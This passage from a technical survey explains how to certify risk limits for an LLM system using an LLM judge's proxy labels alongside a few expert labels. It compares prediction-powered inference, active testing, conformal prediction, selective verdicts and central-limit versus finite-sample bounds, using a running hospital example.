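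The proxy term is a control variate, as in PPI, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed proxy weight w. Setting w = 0 gives an older active-testing estimator called LURE. The variance of the next draw is lowest when q is proportional to the absolute value of the expression in square brackets. The true loss is unknown before labelling, so the method uses the surrogate's estimate of its typical size and mixes in some uniform sampling.

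Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels on four regression datasets and on image classification. They tried proxy weights of 1 and 0.5, and one re-estimated after every 100 labels. Their method generally had a lower median squared error than LURE, random sampling without a proxy, and filling in the missing losses with the surrogate. Filling in the losses was sometimes better with very few labels, and their method with a proxy weight of 1 was no better than random sampling on one image dataset. Combining the corrected estimate with its matching sampling rule was better than using either alone.

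Random sampling beat LURE on the image tasks. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues think the surrogate predicted the losses poorly there, so the weights added noise. Their own method was less sensitive to this problem because the proxy reduced the losses that the weights multiply.

The confidence intervals are valid only in large samples, so they can't directly replace the finite-sample bounds in the ordered search. Re-estimating w from the collected labels also makes the estimate slightly biased. The estimate applies only to the pool, so a hospital interested in future answers has to allow for the chance that its pool is unusual.

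In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) compared several of these methods with a new one that also picks from the remaining pool but updates the proxy as labels arrive. They used eight datasets, labelled between 2.5% and 25% of each pool, and excluded one dataset from the precision results because its intervals were unreliable. At every labelling budget, the new method was more precise than random sampling without a proxy on five of the other seven datasets and less precise on two. Compared with PPI with random labels, it was more precise on four and less precise on three. Its wins included two collections of language-model benchmarks, on which it estimated the accuracy of about 2,200 models.

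Targeting and model updates both contributed to the losses. On the three datasets where the new method lost to PPI, the first update after a label tended to make the model's predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues stopped updating the model, their method beat PPI on all three. On the datasets where updating had improved the predictions, freezing the model made the method do worse than PPI. A hospital that updates its judge on the pharmacist's labels should therefore check that the updates improve the judge's predictions.

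### When the proxy is confidently wrong

The dataset that Wu and colleagues excluded contains 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 are fraudulent. The initial model gave 39 of the fraudulent ones a fraud probability below 1%. With a labelling budget of 2.5%, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true fraud rate in 92% of runs for random labelling, with or without a proxy, but in 63%, 65% and 82% of runs for the three methods that targeted uncertain transactions.

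Wu and colleagues suspect the targeted methods too rarely selected the frauds the model had confidently missed. Half of the sampling probability was spread evenly across all transactions, so each had at least about a 1.25% chance of being labelled. If all 39 of these frauds had only that minimum chance, a run would include none of them about 61% of the time. The estimate would then be too low and the interval too narrow, because the labelled data would show none of these errors. When a run does include one, it counts as 80 missed frauds, and the estimate jumps.

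A betting test stays valid in such a case but loses power, because the lowest labelling probability determines the largest possible V and therefore the largest safe bet. If no errors or flags appear, certification at α = δ = 0.1 takes about 23 × B/π_min labels, where B is the average labelling probability and π_min is the lowest. A policy that checks confident verdicts at a tenth of the average rate therefore needs at least 230 labels to certify anything.

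The two-group example shows how much a higher minimum helps. The table compares uniform labelling, the variance-minimising policy, and an equal mixture of the two. The middle columns give the number of uniformly drawn labels needed to match the precision of 100 labels drawn under each policy. In the "wrong guess" column, the judge has the same overall error rate but errs on 2% of routine answers and only 0.25% of rare-drug answers. The last two columns give the approximate number of labels needed to certify a threshold when the guess is right, assuming the best constant bet and a judge that misses errors but raises no false alarms.

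| Policy | Lowest π | Worth, right guess | Worth, wrong guess | Labels at 5% risk | Labels at 8% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.00% | 100 | 100 | 89 | 360 |
| Fully targeted | 0.59% | 253 | 60 | 93 | 280 |
| Half and half | 0.79% | 216 | 80 | 72 | 230 |

Full targeting gives the most precise estimate if the hospital has guessed correctly where the judge errs, and the least precise if it has guessed wrong. An equal mixture of targeted and uniform sampling gives every answer at least half the average chance of a label, so 100 labels always give an estimate at least as precise as 50 uniformly sampled ones would.

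For certification, the mixture works better than full targeting even when the guess is right, because its higher minimum labelling probability allows bets about a third larger. This more than offsets the extra variance. At 5% risk, where large bets are most useful, full targeting needs slightly more labels than uniform labelling. At a 1% labelling rate, the mixture needs about 7,000 answers to certify the threshold with 5% risk and 23,000 to certify the one with 8% risk, so a hospital with fewer answers would have to label a larger share of them.

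## Calibrating directly on proxy labels with bounded or estimated error

To calibrate directly on the judge's verdicts with a tightened risk limit, the hospital needs to know only an upper limit β on the probability that a verdict is wrong.

### Adding the labeller's error to the proxy risk

When the judge's label for an answer is right, the proxy loss equals the true loss. When the label is wrong, the true loss can exceed the proxy loss by at most 1, because both lie between 0 and 1. So for every answer

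L ≤ L̃ + 1[the proxy label is wrong],

where the last term is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 otherwise. Taking expected values gives

R ≤ E[L̃] + β.

The same β works at every threshold, no matter which answers the judge gets wrong. The hospital can keep the true risk below α by running the ordered search on proxy losses alone with the stricter limit α − β.

Suppose α = 0.1 and β = 0.05. The judge's mistakes could account for half of the limit, so the proxy risk must be at most 5%. With 10,000 proxy losses and δ = 0.1, the Clopper–Pearson test passes a threshold if the judge flags no more than about 470 answers. If β were 0.1 or higher, no threshold could pass, however many answers the judge labelled.

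The stricter limit would have prevented the false pass in the first example of a misleading judge. At that unsafe threshold, the judge misjudged 8.35% of the answers, so the limit on the proxy risk would have been 1.65%. The judge flagged 8.35% of the answers, well above that limit, so the threshold would have failed.

The weak point is β. An accuracy figure from a public benchmark describes other questions and answers, so the hospital has to measure its judge's accuracy on its own data, which takes human labels. To show at δ = 0.1 that β is at most 5%, it needs 45 labelled answers with no disagreements between judge and pharmacist. With 100 labels it can allow one disagreement, but a judge that is wrong about 3% of answers would pass that test in only about 19% of samples.

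### The price of assuming the worst

The inequality is tight only if every mistake hides a loss. With binary losses, the true risk equals the proxy risk plus the share of missed errors minus the share of false alarms. Adding β counts the false alarms as if they were missed errors too, which gives

E[L̃] + β = R + 2 P(L = 0, L̃ = 1).

The excess over the true risk is twice that of the clipped rectifier, which adds only the missed errors. The table shows both for the three judges that each disagreed with the pharmacist on 5% of all answers. The true risk is 10% in every row.

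| Judge | Proxy risk | Proxy risk plus missed errors | Proxy risk plus β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Balanced | 10% | 12.5% | 15% |
| Harsh | 15% | 15% | 20% |

A hospital with its own random sample of labelled answers has no reason to use β. The number of missed errors in the sample cannot exceed the number of disagreements, so with the same labels and the same split of δ, the clipped bound is never higher than the bound that adds β. Adding β makes sense when someone else has established a limit on the labeller's error and the hospital can't check whether the labeller's mistakes are missed errors or false alarms.

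### Conformal prediction without labelled calibration data

Flechsig and Pilz (2025), in *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data*, adapt conformal prediction for a user who receives a trained classifier and an accuracy figure but no labelled data, perhaps for data-protection reasons. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels for each item, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the true label.

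The ordinary method needs true labels. It gives each of n calibration items a score, such as one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true label, and uses the score at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, as a cut-off. The prediction set for a new item contains every label that scores at or below the cut-off. Coverage is at least 1 − α on average over calibration samples, which is weaker than a guarantee that holds for a single sample with probability 1 − δ.

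Flechsig and Pilz replace each true label with the classifier's own prediction. For a classifier with accuracy 1 − β, they state that coverage is at least 1 − α − β. This follows from the argument above:

1. The method scores predicted labels on the calibration items, so the set for a new item contains that item's predicted label with probability at least 1 − α.
2. The predicted label is wrong with probability at most β.
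3. If neither failure happens, the set contains the true label. The probability that at least one of them happens is at most α + β.

Their published proof instead relies on a lemma that is false in general. The lemma states that, with probability 1 − β, the cut-off from predicted labels is at least as high as the cut-off from true labels. If β is larger than α, the misclassified items can fill the top of the list of true scores, and the cut-off from predicted labels is then almost always too low in a large sample. The theorem is still correct, because the three steps above prove it without the lemma.

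Flechsig and Pilz tested the method on the heights and weights of 10,000 people. A random forest trained on 6,000 of them sorted people into four classes, women and men of normal weight or overweight. They set α = 0.05, used 1,000 people for calibration and tested on the other 3,000. With true calibration labels, the prediction sets contained the right class for 95.1% of the test group. With predicted labels, coverage was 86.8%. The estimated accuracy was 88.7%, so the theorem guaranteed coverage of at least 83.7%.

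These results also show a limit of the method. Reporting only the classifier's top guess would have given about 88.7% coverage, which is more than the sets achieved. The cut-off admitted only classes with a probability of at least 0.575, which at most one class can have, so each set contained either the top guess or nothing. The accuracy estimate also came from the same 1,000 labelled people who were enough to reach 95.1% with the ordinary method.

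If a classifier labels its own calibration data, those labels can't reveal its mistakes. The additive bound is useful only if the labeller is more accurate than the system it is calibrating, as the hospital hopes its judge is.

### Estimating the missing scores from a few labelled items

Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score*, explain why predicted labels give too little coverage. The predicted label is the one the classifier considers most likely, so its score is systematically lower than the true label's score, and the cut-off is too low. Their method, SemiCP, uses a few labelled items to repair the scores:

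1. For each labelled item, compute the score of the true label and the score of the predicted label. Record the difference.
2. For each unlabelled item, compute the score of the predicted label and find the labelled item whose predicted-label score is closest.
3. Add that labelled item's difference to the unlabelled item's score.
4. Pool the true scores with the repaired ones and compute the cut-off from all n + N of them.

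PPI corrects one average with one rectifier, whereas SemiCP corrects each score with the error on its nearest labelled neighbour.

Part of the guarantee holds at any sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, coverage differs from its target by at most a bias term plus a sampling error of about √(ln(2/δ) / 2(n + N)). With n = 20 labelled items and δ = 0.1, the sampling error is 27 percentage points without unlabelled data and 1.9 points with N = 4,000 unlabelled items.

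The bias term reflects the difference between the distributions of repaired and true scores. Under additional assumptions about the scores, Zhou and colleagues prove a bound on the bias that shrinks as the number of labelled items grows, but more unlabelled data doesn't remove it. The finite-sample statement is exact, but it includes this bias, whose size the user doesn't know, and the argument that the bias is small is asymptotic.

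With few labels, the bias can be considerable. If the classifier gets all 20 labelled items right, every recorded difference is zero and the repaired scores are the same as the predicted-label scores. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, this happens in about 36% of samples. When it does, the guaranteed coverage for a 90% target drops to roughly 85%, as in Flechsig and Pilz's theorem.

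SemiCP nevertheless performs well on average. In 1,000 trials on CIFAR-10, a dataset of images in ten classes, Zhou and colleagues used 10 labelled and 4,000 unlabelled images. The average gap between actual and target coverage fell from 6.4 percentage points with the labelled images alone to 1.1 with SemiCP, and the average set shrank from 1.6 labels to 1.27. With 20 labelled images, the gap fell by 77%. On ImageNet, with 50 labelled and 20,000 unlabelled images, the gap fell less, from 3.3 to 2.1 points on average over ten types of classifier.

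This measure treats too much coverage and too little as equally bad. With 10 labels and a 90% target, the ordinary method uses the highest calibration score as its cut-off, so it often covers more than the target. For a hospital, the main concern is covering too little, and a smaller average distance doesn't show how often that happens.

### Accepting only confident verdicts

Another way to get reliable proxy labels is to keep only the judge's confident verdicts. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for judges that choose the better of two responses. Such judges often favour whichever response comes first, so SCOPE queries the judge twice, once in each order, and averages the two probabilities that a given response is better. If the average is close to one half, the judge is uncertain or its verdict changed with the order.

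SCOPE uses human-labelled pairs to choose how much uncertainty to tolerate. It takes the most lenient cut-off at which

number of wrong accepted verdicts + 1 ≤ α × number of accepted verdicts.

At α = 0.1, SCOPE allows up to nine wrong verdicts among a hundred accepted ones, while the Clopper–Pearson test at δ = 0.1 would allow only five. SCOPE is more lenient partly because it is designed to control the error rate on average over calibration samples instead of with probability 1 − δ.

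Badshah and colleagues state that this average error rate never exceeds α, but the proof has a gap. It treats a new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs at the chosen cut-off, even though the cut-off was chosen using only the calibration pairs. Suppose α is 10% and a judge is wrong 20% of the time, with confidence unrelated to its accuracy. The ten most confident calibration verdicts are all correct in about 11% of samples, so SCOPE will sometimes accept verdicts. Of the new verdicts it accepts, 20% will be wrong, which is twice the limit.

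In the experiments, confidence was informative and the error rates stayed close to the target. Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 pairs from MT-Bench, a benchmark of chatbot responses with human preferences, and averaged results over 1,000 random splits into calibration and test halves. At α = 0.1, the method accepted 24.6% of the verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter judge, and 9.7% of these were wrong, compared with about 26% without selection. For a 70-billion-parameter judge, it accepted 54.3% of verdicts, and 9.8% of these were wrong.

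*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, a later paper from the same group, is closer to the hospital's problem because its judge decides whether a factual answer is correct. If the judge's confidence is too low, it searches the web and grades the answer again. If its confidence is still too low, it gives no verdict. The researchers calibrated one confidence cut-off for each stage, using 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and 100 random splits.

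With an error limit of α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a 14-billion-parameter judge had 78% of its verdicts accepted on TriviaQA but only 5% on NQ-Open, a harder set of questions. At a looser limit of α = 0.2, web search raised the accepted share on NQ-Open from 7% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter judge. The observed error rates never exceeded the limit. However, another LLM produced the "true" labels by comparing each answer with a reference, so the tests don't show whether the judges agree with human experts.

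The Clopper–Pearson guarantee in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* applies to a pair of cut-offs that the user fixes in advance, but the main procedure searches all pairs and keeps the one that accepts the most verdicts. The paper also reports a version with a Bonferroni correction, which makes the test much stricter here. With 1,000 candidate values for each cut-off, the correction divides δ by a million. If 780 verdicts are accepted at α = 0.1, the share of errors allowed among them falls from about 8% to less than 5%.

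All these methods depend on confident verdicts being more accurate. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, found that this relationship weakens when a judge has to choose among many responses. When they tested a 72-billion-parameter judge on a summarisation dataset, the stricter confidence cut-off gave lower agreement with people in 14% of comparisons between cut-offs with five candidate summaries, and in 34% with twenty. Letting the judge choose from a conformal shortlist largely restored the relationship, but the guarantee for the whole procedure still assumes that greater confidence makes the shortlist more likely to contain the response people prefer.

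### Confident verdicts are not a random sample

A limit on the error rate of accepted verdicts gives little information about the rejected ones. For the smaller judge in the SCOPE experiment, the reported figures imply that about 32% of the rejected verdicts were wrong.

The answers that the judge is confident about also differ from the rest. A judge tends to be confident about common drugs, and the LLM that answers the questions probably makes fewer mistakes about them. Suppose the judge is confident about 60% of the answers. The LLM is wrong on 3% of these and on 15% of the rest, so its overall risk is 7.8%. If the hospital calibrates only on the confident verdicts with a limit of 5%, it will accept the threshold given enough data, even if all those verdicts are correct, because the risk among those answers is only 3%.

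The hospital could count every answer without an accepted verdict as wrong. This is safe, but at α = 0.1 no threshold could pass unless the judge gave confident verdicts on at least 90% of the answers.

A better option is to run the judge on every question after deployment and show an answer only if the judge confidently passes it. A clinician then sees a wrong answer only when an accepted verdict is wrong. If the procedure accepts 78% of verdicts and at most 10% of those are wrong, clinicians see a wrong answer for at most 7.8% of all questions. The selection is no longer a problem because it works the same way in calibration and in use. But the hospital now has to pay to run the judge on every question, and the pharmacist has to handle whatever the judge rejects.

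### Having experts label the uncertain items

If the hospital wants to calibrate on all answers, people can label the ones about which the judge is unsure. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a procedure that guarantees the quality of the resulting dataset. The user chooses the largest acceptable share of wrong labels, β, and a failure probability δ, then proceeds as follows:

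1. Draw items at random and have an expert label some or all of them.
2. For each uncertainty level u, use these labels to compute an upper confidence bound on the share of the dataset that has uncertainty of at most u and a wrong AI label.
3. Find the lowest u at which the bound exceeds β.
4. Have experts label every item at or above that level, and keep the AI labels below it.

The share of wrong AI labels can only grow as u rises, so by the same argument as for the ordered search, the procedure's error exceeds β with probability at most δ. The procedure treats the dataset as fixed, so the items don't have to come from any particular distribution. It remains valid when the uncertainty scores are poor, but it needs more expert labels. If the scores are low where the AI is wrong and high where it is right, experts will label many items that the AI had already labelled correctly.

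Candès and colleagues tested the procedure on three text-labelling tasks with GPT-4o, a 2024 model. They set both β and δ to 0.05 and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. The third column shows the 95th percentile of the share of wrong labels across those runs.

| Task | Expert labels saved | Wrong labels with the procedure | Wrong labels with GPT-4o alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 14% | 4.1% | 37.7% |
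| Stance of headlines on global warming | 28% | 4.6% | 24.8% |
| Misinformation | 18% | 3.8% | 18.6% |

A fixed rule that kept every AI label with a stated uncertainty below 10% saved far more on the last two tasks but left 10.1% and 7.1% of the labels wrong. Better uncertainty scores help. When Candès and colleagues trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article, the saving on the political-bias task rose to 42%.

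*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes this as a dataset-level guarantee, so the expert labels count towards the accuracy. If 14% of the items keep their AI labels and 4% of the whole dataset is wrong, more than a quarter of those AI labels are wrong. A user who treated the AI-labelled items alone as 95% accurate would greatly overestimate their accuracy.

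The guarantee also covers only the items in the dataset, so the hospital needs one more step to bound the error rate on future questions. With 10,000 answers and β = 0.05, at most 500 labels are incorrect. The number of true errors is then at most the number of answers labelled wrong plus 500, and the hospital can use this total in the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the labelling and the bound each have a failure probability of 0.05, a threshold passes at α = 0.1 with up to 450 answers labelled wrong.

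With the savings in the table, the pharmacist would still have to label between 7,200 and 8,600 of the 10,000 answers, whereas the clipped procedure in the earlier worked example certified a threshold with 100 labels. Certified labelling is therefore a poor way to save labels in a single calibration. It suits an organisation that needs an accurate dataset for many purposes and would otherwise pay experts to label all of it.

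## Whether approximate guarantees are safe with few labels

The betting and clipped bounds hold at any sample size. Einbinder and colleagues also tested a third bound, based on the central limit theorem. The theorem states that the average of many independent numbers is approximately normally distributed, whatever the distribution of the numbers themselves. For the corrected losses W, the bound is

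upper bound = average of W + z × s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of W in the sample and z depends on δ (1.28 at δ = 0.1).

The central-limit bound is usually lower than the finite-sample bounds, so it certifies more thresholds. In large samples, its margin is about 1.28 standard errors at δ = 0.1, compared with √(2 ln(1/δ)), or about 2.15, for the betting bound that Einbinder and colleagues use. However, the central-limit bound's failure probability is only approximately δ, and the approximation can be poor with few labels. The finite-sample bounds fail with probability at most δ, but with few labels they may not certify any threshold.

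### What the approximation gains and risks

The trade-off is easiest to see without a judge. The table compares the central-limit test with the exact Clopper–Pearson test when the hospital has 100 pharmacist labels and δ = 0.1. A false pass means certifying a threshold whose true risk is just above the limit. This should happen in at most 10% of samples.

| Risk limit α | Errors allowed, central limit | False passes | Errors allowed, exact | False passes |
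|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 11.7% | 5 | 5.8% |
| 5% | 2 | 11.8% | 1 | 3.7% |
| 3% | 1 | 19.5% | 0 | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0 | 36.6% | Cannot pass | 0% |

With 100 labels and a risk limit of 10%, the approximation does little harm. It allows one more error than the exact test, which raises the probability of certifying a threshold with a true risk of 5% from 62% to 77%, and its false-pass rate exceeds the permitted rate by less than two percentage points. At a limit of 1%, the approximation passes any threshold with no observed errors, which happens more than a third of the time when the true risk is 1%. The exact test can't pass any threshold at that limit, because it needs at least 230 labels.

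In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found similar problems in simulated benchmarks. They drew true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1 and generated datasets of 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right, the interval shrinks to a single point. Bootstrap intervals, which estimate uncertainty by resampling the data, also contained the true accuracy too rarely.

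Bowyer and colleagues consider Clopper–Pearson too conservative and recommend the Wilson interval, a better normal approximation, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. But their simulation averages coverage over all accuracies, whereas risk control must hold whatever the true risk is. With 100 labels and a 2% risk limit, the one-sided Wilson bound passes a threshold with no observed errors, which gives a false-pass rate of about 13%. The Bayesian upper bound equals the Clopper–Pearson bound with one extra correct answer, so it certifies barely more than Clopper–Pearson does.

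### When the sample contains no missed errors

A good judge makes the approximation less reliable, because the corrected losses then depend on rare disagreements. Suppose the judge flags 9% of answers, misses errors in another 2%, and raises no false alarms. The true risk is 11%, which exceeds α = 0.1, so the hospital should reject the threshold.

The probability that 100 random labels contain no missed error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13. In such a sample, the judge and the pharmacist agree on every answer, so the rectifier and its estimated variance are both zero. The central-limit bound then includes no margin for missed errors and accounts only for uncertainty in the 10,000 proxy losses. The upper bound is typically about 9.4%, and the hospital certifies the threshold.

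A stricter δ doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying a variance of zero by a larger z still gives zero. At δ = 0.001, the hospital would certify this threshold in about 9% of samples instead of at most 0.1%.

The clipped procedure allows for errors absent from the sample. Even with no missed errors in 100 labels, its exact bound on the frequency of such errors is about 2.4% at δ₂ = 0.09. Adding the bound on the expected proxy loss gives about 12.1%, so the threshold fails.

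Violations can become more frequent as the judge improves, but they also become smaller. If the judge flags 9.2% of answers and misses errors in another 1%, the true risk is 10.2%, and the central-limit bound certifies the threshold in about 34% of samples. When the sample shows no missed errors, the bound still covers the judge's flags, so the true risk is unlikely to exceed the limit by much more than the share of answers with missed errors.

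False alarms have the opposite effect. If the judge occasionally flags a correct answer but the sample contains no such case, the estimated risk is too high, and the hospital may reject a safe threshold.

A larger sample helps only if it contains more errors that the judge missed. When these errors cause most of the uncertainty, the standard first correction to the normal approximation gives a false-pass rate of about 14% for a sample expected to contain ten of them, about 13% for twenty, and about 11% for a hundred. If the judge misses errors in 1% of answers, a sample needs about 2,000 labels to contain twenty missed errors on average.

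### Image classification with few labels

Einbinder and colleagues compared the bounds on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 image classifier with about 81% accuracy. As in their earlier example, the system returned sets of possible labels, and the classifier's top guess was the proxy label. They set α = 0.15 and δ = 0.1, so the limit required the sets to contain the true label for at least 85% of images. They split the 50,000 images at random 100 times, each time using half as the test set and drawing both the labelled and the proxy-only images from the other half.

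With 130 labelled images, the central-limit version fell below 85% coverage in 18% of the splits. If the true failure rate were 10%, 100 independent splits would produce 18 or more failures only about 1% of the time. The splits reuse the same images, so this calculation is rough, but chance is an unlikely explanation. The experiment is also a hard case for the approximation because the only errors the proxy can make are missed losses.

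The other methods compared as follows:

- Using labels alone with the exact bound controlled the risk, but with few labels coverage was often well above 85% and varied widely between splits.
- The clipped procedure gave the best results among the valid methods when labels were scarce.
- The general procedure with a betting bound was valid at every sample size. It was very conservative with few labels but tended to overtake both exact methods as the number grew.
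- The naive method, which treated proxy labels as true ones, failed to reach 85% coverage. It failed even though the researchers adjusted it to always include the classifier's top guess.

Methods with lower coverage also returned smaller sets, so the naive method's sets looked the most informative.

In a second experiment, Einbinder and colleagues kept the number of labels at 130 and gradually replaced wrong proxy labels with correct ones. As proxy accuracy rose, the clipped procedure's coverage varied less, its average moved closer to 85%, and the sets became smaller. Coverage stayed somewhat too high even with accurate proxies, which the researchers attribute to splitting δ. The small labelled sample probably matters more, because with 130 labels and no missed losses, the exact bound on missed losses is 1.84% at δ₂ = 0.09 and would fall only to 1.76% with the full δ of 0.1.

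### Why the better finite-sample bound depends on sample size

The general procedure does badly with few labels because the wide range of the corrected losses keeps each bet to one third at most. Even if all n corrected losses are identical, the bound is then above their average by

3(δ^(−1/n) − 1), or roughly 3 ln(1/δ)/n.

The table shows, in percentage points, this minimum margin for their two experiments and the clipped procedure's bound on missed losses when the sample contains none.

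| Experiment | Calibration labels | δ | Betting, minimum margin | Clipped, no missed losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 130 | 0.1 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Film reviews | 150 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 3.1 |
| Film reviews | 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

With 130 ImageNet labels, the range alone takes up more than a third of the 15% limit. With 1,000, the range has little effect, and the looseness from splitting δ and adding two margins in the clipped procedure matters more. This looseness is greatest when the two margins are similar in size. In the ImageNet experiment, they became more similar as n grew, because each additional labelled image left one fewer for the proxy-only set.

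### Stopping early on film reviews

The second dataset consisted of film reviews that Phi-3-Mini, a small LLM with about 93% accuracy, classified as positive or negative. The model read each review in steps and stopped when its confidence passed a threshold. The loss was 1 if its classification at that point was wrong but would have been right after it read the full review. The expected loss had to be at most α = 0.1, with δ = 0.01, among the reviews on which the model had stopped by any given step. Phi-3-Mini also supplied proxy labels for 50,000 reviews.

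With 300 human labels, 150 were used to choose the candidate thresholds and 150 for calibration. The central-limit version stopped earliest. Among the finite-sample methods, the clipped procedure stopped earlier than the method using human labels alone at most steps, while the general procedure never stopped early.

Because of its minimum margin, the general procedure needs at least 141 labelled reviews to certify a limit of 10% at δ = 0.01, even if it sees no losses. Only reviews that have already stopped count at a given step, so 150 labels are too few for any step at which much of the sample is still being read. Under equally favourable conditions, the exact test with labels alone needs 44 reviews, and the clipped procedure needs slightly more. In practice there are some losses, and the clipped procedure can use the 50,000 proxy-labelled reviews to estimate how common they are.

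With 4,000 labels, 2,000 of them used for calibration, the order reversed. The general procedure stopped earlier than the procedure using labels alone and performed about as well as the central-limit version, while the clipped procedure lost its advantage.

False alarms may have contributed. If the proxy label was the model's own verdict on the full review, the proxy loss was 1 whenever the early and full verdicts differed, but the true loss was 1 only if the full verdict was also correct. The proxy would then never miss a loss, but it would raise a false alarm whenever the early verdict was right and the full verdict was wrong. Clipping doesn't correct for false alarms, so more labels can't remove the excess they add to its bound.

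This would also explain why the central-limit version kept the risk below its limit on film reviews but failed too often on ImageNet. When a proxy's only errors are false alarms, a sample with too few of them makes the method more cautious. The film experiment therefore doesn't show that the approximation would be safe with a judge that misses errors.

### Tuning the proxy weight on the same labels

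The central-limit approach also lets the hospital tune the proxy weight on the same labels it uses for the bound. In PPI++, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe this tuning as essentially never worse than using the labels alone or the proxy at full weight. In the ImageNet experiment, the tuned central-limit version gave the least conservative sets.

With few labels, tuning can add noise because the tuned weight is itself an estimate. Eyre and Madras (2024), in *Regression for the Mean*, found that PPI++ can do worse than labels alone when labels are scarce. They compare it to ordinary regression, which is also unstable in small samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculate when tuning helps, assuming an unlimited number of proxy labels. For normally distributed data, the correlation between true and proxy values must exceed 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human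 labels. This threshold is 0.24 with 20 labels and 0.10 with 100.

The second problem is that tuning the weight can make the usual variance estimate too low, which affects the guarantee. The tuned weight minimizes the estimated variance in the sample, so the estimate is no higher than the truly best weight would give in the same sample, even though the actual variance can't be lower than with that best weight. Mani and colleagues demonstrate this problem, and in their experiments on real data the intervals tended to be too narrow.

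They also analyse cross-fitting as a remedy, where each half of the labels uses the weight tuned on the other half. This makes the estimate unbiased but raises the required correlation for normal data to 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.14 with 100 labels. Cross-fitting doesn't help the hospital if neither half contains a missed error.

### A test on thresholds for cheaper models

Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) compared central-limit and betting bounds on a related problem in *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*. A cheap model processes each record, and if its confidence falls below a threshold, a more expensive model processes the record instead. The expensive model also provides the reference labels. An older method, SUPG, sets the threshold with a central-limit bound, while their method, BARGAIN, uses the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas.

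With a target of 90% and δ = 0.1, SUPG met its target on average in every test on eight real datasets except for a recall target on one text dataset, where it had to find at least 90% of a small number of relevant records. Zeighami and colleagues then relabeled about 100 ImageNet images with similar confidence scores as relevant. In some cases, SUPG then missed its recall target in more than 75% of runs. A sample of 400 labels can easily contain too few of these images to show that the threshold excludes them. SUPG also samples some records more often than others, so the normal approximation is not the only cause of this failure.

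A betting version with uniform sampling met the target throughout, but on the unmodified ImageNet data only 0.1% of the images it returned were relevant, compared with 90.3% for SUPG. Relevant images make up 0.1% of the dataset, so the method was no more precise than returning every image. Zeighami and colleagues prove that any method that samples high-scoring records more often and guarantees recall on every possible dataset must have low precision when relevant records are rare. They restore high precision by weakening the guarantee so that it ignores relevant records in score ranges where such records are very rare.

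For accuracy targets, the finite-sample guarantee didn't reduce performance. BARGAIN avoided more calls to the expensive model than SUPG on seven of the eight datasets. On Wikipedia discussions, it avoided 48% of calls, compared with 4% for SUPG. Much of this advantage may come from its sampling method, which tests thresholds in order and labels only records relevant to the current one. A simpler method with Hoeffding's bound avoided no calls on four datasets.

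### Choosing between the bounds

There are good arguments for approximate bounds in many uses. Zrnic and Candès report that central-limit intervals had correct coverage across different estimation problems, types of data and sample sizes. The approximation is also easier to combine with cross-fitting and a tuned weight. Clopper–Pearson isn't available for graded losses, and the betting bound may be too wide to be useful with few labels. When true and proxy losses differ slightly on most items, the sample gives a reasonable estimate of the variance of those differences. But graded losses have the same problem as binary ones if the true and proxy losses nearly always agree and occasionally differ by 1.

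Bowyer and colleagues accept that central-limit methods are usually sufficient when their assumptions hold. But they argue that better alternatives are just as easy to use and no worse in large samples, and they reject the idea that the approximation becomes safe above some fixed sample size.

Finite-sample bounds also have assumptions. Clopper–Pearson intervals, for example, treat the questions as independent. In another simulation by Bowyer and colleagues, questions came in related groups, such as several about the same text. Clopper–Pearson intervals no longer had the right coverage, and neither did central-limit intervals with the usual correction for grouping.

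Whether to use an approximate guarantee depends mainly on how many missed errors the labelled sample is likely to contain and how much harm a slightly higher risk would do. An actual failure rate of 14% instead of 10% may be acceptable to a developer who is comparing prompts and will test the winner again, but not to a hospital that has promised a regulator that δ is 0.1.

In the earlier worked example, the judge flags 5% of the answers and misses errors in 1%, so the true risk is 6%. With 100 labels, the central-limit bound would certify the threshold in about 93% of samples, compared with 73% for the clipped procedure. If the judge still flagged 5% but missed errors in slightly over 5%, the true risk would be just above the limit, and the central-limit bound would wrongly certify the threshold in about 14% of samples. If the judge flagged slightly over 9% and missed errors in 1%, the true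 risk would again be just above the limit, but the bound would wrongly certify the threshold in about 36% of samples.

The hospital can simulate such cases before labelling begins and choose a bound whose failure rate is acceptable for every miss rate it considers plausible. It has to choose before it sees the results, because if it computes both bounds and uses whichever one passes, it has only the approximate bound's weaker guarantee.

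## How many human labels a proxy can save

The savings from a proxy are much smaller when measured by effective sample size than the factors of 100 to 1,000 that Csillag and colleagues report relative to the length of the stream. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) found that earlier uses of PPI in LLM evaluation rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50% and never doubled it. They also prove that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at most double the effective sample size.

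### The factor-of-two limit

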